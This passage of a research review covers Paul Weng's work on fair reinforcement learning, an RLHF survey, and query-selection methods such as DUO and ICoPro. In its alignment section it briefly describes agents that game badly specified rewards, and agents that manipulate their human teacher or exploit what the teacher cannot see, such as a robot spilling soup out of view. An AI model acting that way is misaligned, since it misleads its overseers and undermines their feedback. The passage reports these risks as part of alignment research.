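Every fair algorithm got a higher Gini score than its standard version in every simulation where the authors tested it. In the conservation test, the standard algorithms produced more animals overall but much less equal densities of the two species. Fair DQN did well in the conservation test but worse than the policy-gradient methods on traffic, where fair PPO was best. The authors describe the loss in average waiting time as limited. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 made little difference to fair PPO on traffic, so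 the gap between discounted and average rewards seems to matter less in practice than in theory.

### Many agents, and the price of fairness

One controller cannot always run a whole system. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at ICML in 2021, studies groups of agents that each observe only part of the system. Zimmer and Claire Glanois were equal first authors, and their co-authors were Siddique and Weng.

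Each agent learns two policies. The self-oriented policy is trained to do well for the agent's own users. The team-oriented policy is trained to raise the fairness score of the whole group, using the first policy's recommendation and the neighbours' current utilities. Agents start training with the self-oriented policy and switch gradually to the team-oriented one, completing the change halfway through, so they learn how to collect rewards before they learn when to forgo them. When Zimmer and colleagues instead trained a single network on the two goals in turn, it lost much of what it had learned about the first.

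The trade-off involved in fairness is clearest in a small test in which four agents share one resource. The table compares these agents with selfish agents and with FEN, an earlier fairness method by Jiang and Lu. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the agents' utilities divided by their mean, so a lower value means more equal utilities.

| Agents | Resource use | Lowest utility | Highest utility | Coefficient of variation |
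|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Selfish | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.64 |
| FEN, average utility known to all | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Gini, learning signals shared with all | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Gini, signals shared with neighbours only | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.07 |

Fairness therefore reduced the resource's use by 9% and raised the worst-off agent's utility from 0 to 0.20, compared with 0.25 under an equal split of the full resource. Most of this gain disappeared when agents could share learning signals only with their neighbours during training. An agent's neighbours in this test were those within one square of it, so it probably learned too little about the others to treat them fairly.

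The two-policy design wasn't necessary here, as a simpler network with the same Gini score did just as well. The design made a large difference in a harder game where ten characters grow faster as they collect resources, which lets early leaders pull further ahead.

Fairness doesn't always reduce overall performance. On a grid of nine junctions, the Gini agents had the lowest total waiting time, while selfish agents did worse than traffic lights on a fixed cycle. A selfish agent can push its junction's queue onto the next one, so cooperation helps everybody.

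### Who chooses the weights

In the experiments, each weight is half the one before. With two parties, the worse-off one counts only twice as much as the other, but with 16 computers, the worst-off counts 32,768 times as much as the best-off, and the four worst-off have about 94% of the total weight. A steeper drop in the conservation test, with each weight a tenth of the one before, led to similar conclusions.

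Some people may also have a stronger claim than others, such as customers who pay for a better service. To account for this, Yu, Siddique and Weng (2023) added a second set of weights in *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions*. Roughly, someone with twice the entitlement counts as two people. If Ann's entitlement is two-thirds and Ben's is one-third, (10, 2) scores 6 and now beats (5, 5), while (2, 10) scores 3.3.

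In the conservation test, the authors gave the otters 90% of the weight, which offset the abalone's naturally much higher density, and one algorithm nearly equalised the two densities. They also improved fair DQN by adding the rewards so far to its input, so that it could correct for past unfairness, and by allowing randomised policies. With both changes, it achieved a higher average density than standard DQN, even though standard DQN is designed to maximise that average.

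Yu and colleagues have the system's designer set both sets of weights in the problem description, and Zimmer and colleagues leave the choice of welfare function open. Anyone can see what the agent is maximising, but the algorithm doesn't determine whether weights of 0.75 and 0.25 are fairer than 0.6 and 0.4. The people affected have a say only if the designer asks them.

Researchers also disagree about which fairness function to use. Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, proposed four axioms for fair objectives and proved that only Nash welfare, which multiplies the utilities, satisfies them all. Nash welfare and the Gini score can rank outcomes differently. Nash welfare is higher for (10, 3) than for (5, 5), at 30 versus 25, while the Gini score is higher for (5, 5), at 5 versus 4.75.

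A big practical advantage of Nash welfare is that the units don't matter. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten, every product grows tenfold and the ranking stays the same. The Gini ranking can flip. With Ann's utilities multiplied by ten, (100, 2) scores 26.5 and (50, 5) scores 16.25, so the outcome that used to lose now wins. But Nash welfare needs positive utilities, and the traffic tests use negative ones to penalize waiting. Zimmer and colleagues ran into this problem with α-fairness, a family of functions that includes one equivalent to Nash welfare.

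The Gini function therefore needs everyone's utility on a common scale. In the conservation test, the authors had to convert otter numbers and abalone densities into comparable rewards before they could assess balance. In Paris, Weng had tried to spare designers this sort of numerical choice, but the Gini function requires it.

*From Fair Solutions to Compromise Solutions in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Siddique and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to any concave function of the expected rewards. Such functions generally favour balanced results. The paper, which has Weng as its last author and appeared in a journal issue in August 2025, covers both fairness among people and compromises among criteria such as cost and speed. Compromise methods usually look for the policy closest to an ideal point, as in Weng's 2016 paper. The researchers report better results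 than from reward engineering, in which a designer adjusts a single reward by hand, but someone still has to choose the concave function.

Siddique has since worked on this limitation at the University of Texas at San Antonio, without Weng. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to learn a set of fair policies, since a policy trained for one set of preferences may not suit another. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues instead adjust an agent after its ordinary training, so that they don't have to retrain it for fairness, which would take more resources and could be dangerous.

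### Robots, readable policies and routing

In China, Weng also started working on robots with Zimmer and Juan Rojas, a roboticist who was at Guangdong University of Technology in Guangzhou until 2020. Rojas's CV lists three full papers with Weng between 2020 and 2022. The first used data augmentation, which transforms recorded training examples into extra ones, so that a robot needs less practice. The other two were about tuning a learning algorithm's settings automatically and planning when rewards are rare. Weng returned to symmetry in robot movements in a 2025 paper.

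Weng continued two other lines of research after he left Shanghai. One is interpretable RL, which aims for policies that people can read and check, for example as logical rules. It led to an ICML 2022 paper on learning such rules and a survey in 2024. The other uses machine learning for combinatorial problems, such as finding a short route through many cities or packing items that arrive one at a time. This work includes INViT, a routing method presented at ICML in 2024, and ASAP, a bin-packing method from 2025.

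## Duke Kunshan: learning from human feedback and a position on alignment

In December 2023, around the time of his move to Duke Kunshan, Weng and three researchers at LMU Munich posted *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Timo Kaufmann was the first author. The other two were Viktor Bengs and Eyke Hüllermeier, who had worked with Weng on the racing papers ten years earlier. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025.

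In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's reactions to what an agent does define its goal, usually through a reward function that the agent learns from those reactions. OpenAI had recently used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and much of the new research was about language models. Kaufmann and colleagues also discuss language models but focus on control tasks, such as moving a robot or playing a video game.

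### What counts as human feedback

The field has two overlapping names, preference-based RL and RLHF. In 2011, two groups independently introduced preference-based RL, in which an agent learns its goal from comparisons. The term RLHF appeared roughly a decade later and at first meant the same thing. Researchers often cite a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues as the start of RLHF, but that paper uses the older name.

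Kaufmann and colleagues separate the two by the type of feedback. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Feedback | Example | Preference-based RL | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing or ranking behaviour | "The first walk is better than the second" | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing states or actions | "Left is better than right here" | Yes | Yes |
| Critiques and scores | "Bad", or 3 out of 10 | No | Yes |
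| Corrections and advice | "You should have braked" | No | Yes |
| Natural language and implicit feedback | A spoken comment, or a frown | No | Yes |

Under this definition, preference-based RL is part of RLHF, and so is Weng's 2014 work on racing. The authors present the distinction as their reading of current usage. Other researchers limit preference-based RL to methods that learn a policy directly, without a reward function.

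The survey's scope is narrower than its definition. It mainly covers work after 2017 in which an agent learns a reward model, an estimate of the reward function, and then trains on it. Human feedback must be the only source of information about the goal, and it must arrive during training without making the agent wait for each answer.

Researchers can train a separate reward model with standard supervised learning and test it by itself. The model can also score behaviour that nobody has judged, so the agent can practise without a person watching everything it does.

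The authors also explain why they prefer feedback to demonstrations. Several reward functions can explain the same demonstration, and an agent that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform its teacher. Some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate well. People also don't always behave as they would want a machine to. For example, a driver who tailgates may still want a self-driving car to keep its distance.

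### The position on alignment

Kaufmann and colleagues connect this to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. They start with badly specified rewards. Some game-playing agents have collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others have quit a game early to avoid a penalty. Outside games, a similar mistake in the reward could lead a care robot to injure someone.

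The authors argue that feedback can avoid some of these mistakes because it is often closer to the true goal than a hand-written reward function. They call RLHF "an important early step" towards aligning agents with human values and a foundation for further work.

They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about how well it works. An agent might learn to manipulate its teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, or to exploit errors in the teacher's judgement. Suppose the person judging the tray robot sees only what happens in the ward. A robot that spills soup in the corridor then gets the same marks as one that spills nothing. Asking the person more questions doesn't help, because they still can't see the corridor.

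The authors don't try to settle this debate and refer readers to a 2023 survey by Stephen Casper and colleagues for the details. All four share the position. Weng's Duke Kunshan University page describes his research on control, optimisation and preferences, but includes no statement of his own on AI risk or governance.

### DUO: choosing which questions to ask

Weng's next papers on human feedback mostly address the more practical problem of how to learn more from each answer. His main co-authors were Xuening Feng, Zhaohui Jiang and Yifei Zhu, all at his former institute in Shanghai. Feng and Jiang had worked with him on readable policies in 2021.

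*DUO*, a paper by Feng, Jiang and colleagues for the 2025 AAAI conference, studies agents that learn from comparisons. The agent practises, using its current reward model to judge how well it is doing. From time to time, it shows a teacher pairs of short clips of its behaviour, asks which clip in each pair is better, and updates the reward model.

To learn numbers from these answers, the agent needs an assumption about how rewards affect choices. Like most work on RLHF, DUO uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

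P(clip 1 beats clip 0) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁))

R₀ and R₁ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. If the totals are equal, the teacher is equally likely to pick either clip. If clip 1 has a total of 2 and clip 0 a total of 1, the teacher picks clip 1 about 73% of the time. With totals of 5 and 1, this rises to 98%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the teacher's actual answers as probable as possible.

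This is more tolerant of wrong answers than Weng and Zanuttini's interactive value iteration, in which one wrong answer could permanently rule out the right reward function. Here a mistake only pushes the estimate in the wrong direction, and later answers can outweigh it. The tradeoff is that the designer has to assume people's mistakes follow this particular curve.

DUO stands for diverse, uncertain and on-policy, the three qualities a query is meant to have. The method applies these criteria in reverse order.

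DUO first favours runs that the agent's current policy would be likely to produce. The agent improves by adjusting actions it takes, so an accurate reward for something it no longer does is of little use. DUO scores each stored run by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the current policy gives to its actions. It drops runs that score below average and samples the rest in proportion to how far above average they are. If the average is −100, DUO is twice as likely to select a run at −60 as one at −80, and it never selects one at −110. This lets the agent reuse old runs that are still relevant instead of generating new ones. DUO then cuts clips from the selected runs and pairs them at random.

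Next, DUO identifies pairs for which the reward model's prediction is uncertain. The agent trains three neural networks as separate reward models, and each predicts the probability that the teacher will prefer clip 1. DUO discards a pair if all three networks predict the same preference. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predictions.

| Predictions of the three networks | Average | Gap |
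|---|---:|---:|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

An earlier method selects pairs whose average prediction is close to one half, so it would slightly favor the second pair. But every network's prediction for that pair is close to one half. A person would probably find it hard to judge, and the answer would teach the agent little. DUO instead selects the first pair, where the networks' predictions conflict and any answer shows that at least one network is wrong.

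Finally, DUO removes near-duplicates, because the agent asks its questions in batches and the most uncertain pairs may all be uncertain for the same reason. It describes each pair by the difference in predicted reward at each moment of the two clips, groups similar pairs with a standard clustering method, and asks only about the pair nearest the centre of each group. It compares rewards instead of appearances because many failures look different but are equally bad. For example, a teacher doesn't need to rank a robot's falls forwards, backwards and sideways against each other.

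### How well DUO worked

Feng and colleagues tested DUO on seven simulated tasks, with five runs of each. They compared it with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, and with four other extensions of PEBBLE (SURF, RUNE, MRN and QPA). As an upper bound, they also trained an agent that could see the true reward.

| Task | Query budget | DUO's result |
|---|---:|---|
| Walker: walk | 200 | Best of the six |
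| Cheetah: run | 200 | Slightly behind QPA |
| Quadruped: walk | 1,000 | Best, and close to the upper bound |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | Best |
| Open a drawer | 4,000 | Best |
| Open a door | 4,000 | About the same as the others, but learned faster |
| Open a window | 400 | Best |

The main results are learning curves, which plot reward for the first three tasks and success rate for the others. On the door task, DUO needed only about 2,760 queries, while the other methods used almost their whole budget. (The paper gives that budget as 4,000 in one place and 5,000 in another.)

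Part of DUO's advantage came from timing. Removing near-duplicates leaves fewer questions in each batch, so the same budget lasts longer and the teacher is still answering when the agent has become more skilled. Spreading out the other methods' questions in a similar way improved all of them on the quadruped task, but DUO still did better. Removing any one of DUO's three steps made it worse.

In all these tests, the teacher was a program that had access to the true reward and always picked the clip with more of it. DUO was also tested with five kinds of imperfect programmed teacher. It still outperformed nearly all its rivals, but it fell slightly behind QPA when the teacher gave wrong answers at random, which is a concern because people also make mistakes.

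Only one experiment used feedback from a person. That person, who already knew the task, taught a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and wave its right hind leg, answering 150 queries for DUO and another 150 for PEBBLE. After training, the DUO agent succeeded in all ten tests, while the PEBBLE agent could hardly stand. The result is encouraging for a behaviour that would be tedious to describe in a formula, but it comes from one teacher and, apparently, one trained agent per method.

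At ten seconds per answer, a person would need 25 minutes to get through a budget of 150 queries and almost 28 hours for 10,000. DUO makes better use of a budget, but some of these tasks still need far more answers than most people would give.

### Asking which comparison is easier

A choice between two clips doesn't directly show how strongly someone prefers one to the other. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people disagree or change their minds, which takes many answers. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a "distinguishability query". The labeler sees two pairs of clips, says which pair is easier to judge, and then picks the better clip in that pair only.

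The idea is that a comparison is easier when the difference in value is larger. If the labeler prefers A to B and finds that pair easier to compare than C and D, the agent learns that A's value exceeds B's by more than the gap between C and D. The labeler does not have to give a number or choose between C and D.

Such an answer can help with the two-state example from Weng's 2011 paper. If the big reward is worth 1 and an empty step 0, action b is best when the small reward is worth less than 0.8. If someone finds it easier to tell the big reward from the small one than the small one from none, the difference in value between the big and small rewards must be the larger one. The small reward is then worth less than 0.5, so b is best. If they find the second comparison easier, the small reward is worth more than 0.5, which narrows the range but doesn't settle whether b is best.

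An earlier version of *Comparing Comparisons* appeared at a 2024 workshop on human feedback for AI alignment, and the full paper followed at ICML in July 2025. It adds a way to select queries that balances how much an answer would teach the agent against how easy it is to give. The paper's plain-language summary reports that, on simulated tasks in which robots move or handle objects, the agent learned faster than with previous methods and the questions were easier to answer. *Comparing Comparisons* found the method most promising in classical control tasks, where the strength of a preference matters most for choosing between risky options.

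The weak point is the assumption that an easier comparison reflects a stronger preference. Two clips can be easy to compare because the difference is obvious, even if the labeler doesn't care much about it, as when a robot stops one step short of a line in one clip and crosses it in the other. The labeler also has to watch four clips instead of two, which offsets some of the effort saved by the easier question.

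In ResponseRank (2025), Kaufmann worked with Hüllermeier, without Weng, to get the same information without the extra question. It uses clues such as how long a person takes to answer. These clues are often unreliable, since a person may answer slowly because they are tired, so ResponseRank compares them only within carefully chosen groups of answers.

### Corrections and imperfect rewards

Designers often have a rough idea of the right reward even when they can't specify it exactly. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combines such a rough reward, called a proxy, with occasional human corrections. Five of the nine authors worked at the games company NetEase, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. The method falls outside the main scope of the RLHF survey because human feedback isn't its only source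 of information about the goal.

The labeler watches a short stretch of behaviour and can pick one moment to show what the agent should have done instead. If everything looks fine, they can make no correction. The agent, called ICoPro, then learns in two phases.

ICoPro is a form of Q-learning. In the first phase, it learns to imitate the corrections. If it estimates the value of accelerating at 5 and braking at 4, but the labeler says it should have braked, ICoPro adjusts its estimates until braking's value exceeds that of every other action by a fixed margin.

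In the second phase, the agent continues with ordinary Q-learning on the proxy reward, which spreads the effect of a correction to the situations leading up to it. It keeps training on the corrections so that it doesn't forget them. In situations that nobody has corrected, it uses the choices of a recent copy of itself as labels. This stops its behaviour from changing too abruptly and reduces the number of human labels it needs.

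Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on motorway driving and ten Atari games, with labels for at most 1% of the agent's steps. Previously trained agents provided the labels. The table gives average scores for five of the games with the larger label budget. For corrections alone, it shows the better of two imitation methods.

| Game | Proxy reward only | Corrections only | ICoPro | Labeler |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
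| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Boxing | 2 | 25 | 62 | 66 |
| Frostbite | 2,766 | 3,410 | 4,818 | 5,648 |
| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |

Using both sources was usually much better than using either alone, and in Seaquest the agent outscored its teacher. ICoPro also performed well when up to a quarter of the corrections were random.

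The Atari results, though, are weaker evidence about misleading rewards, because the proxy was the sign of each change in the score, the same signal the labelers had learned from. They mainly show that a skilled tutor speeds up learning. The driving tests are more relevant because they used several proxies, some unlike the labeler's own reward. ICoPro reached the labeler's level with all of them, while an agent trained only on the proxy often ended up driving poorly.

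Weng and his co-authors also ran a small study with real people, who gave 500 corrections per task. In Pong, ICoPro scored 7.83, compared with −11.26 for an agent that only imitated the corrections. It also learned to hit the ball with more of the paddle, as a person would, whereas the simulated expert tended to use the corner. In the motorway task, with a proxy reward that only penalised crashes, it learned to overtake at high speed. It crashed in 22% of episodes, a clear improvement on the 41% for pure imitation but still unacceptable for a real car.

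ICoPro works only when the agent has a limited set of actions to choose from, and it picks the clips to show the labeler at random instead of using DUO's selection method. More fundamentally, the two sources can correct each other only if they go wrong in different places. If the proxy rewards speeding and the labeler likes speed too, the method will not make the car slow down. Jiang and colleagues leave the question of when combining the two sources is certain to help for future work.

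Jiang, Feng, Weng and Zhu also applied human feedback to video streaming, in a 2025 ACM Multimedia paper on adapting a stream to individual viewers. It is one of four conference papers on human feedback that Weng published that year. A February 2026 version of the computer science bibliography dblp lists no later ones.
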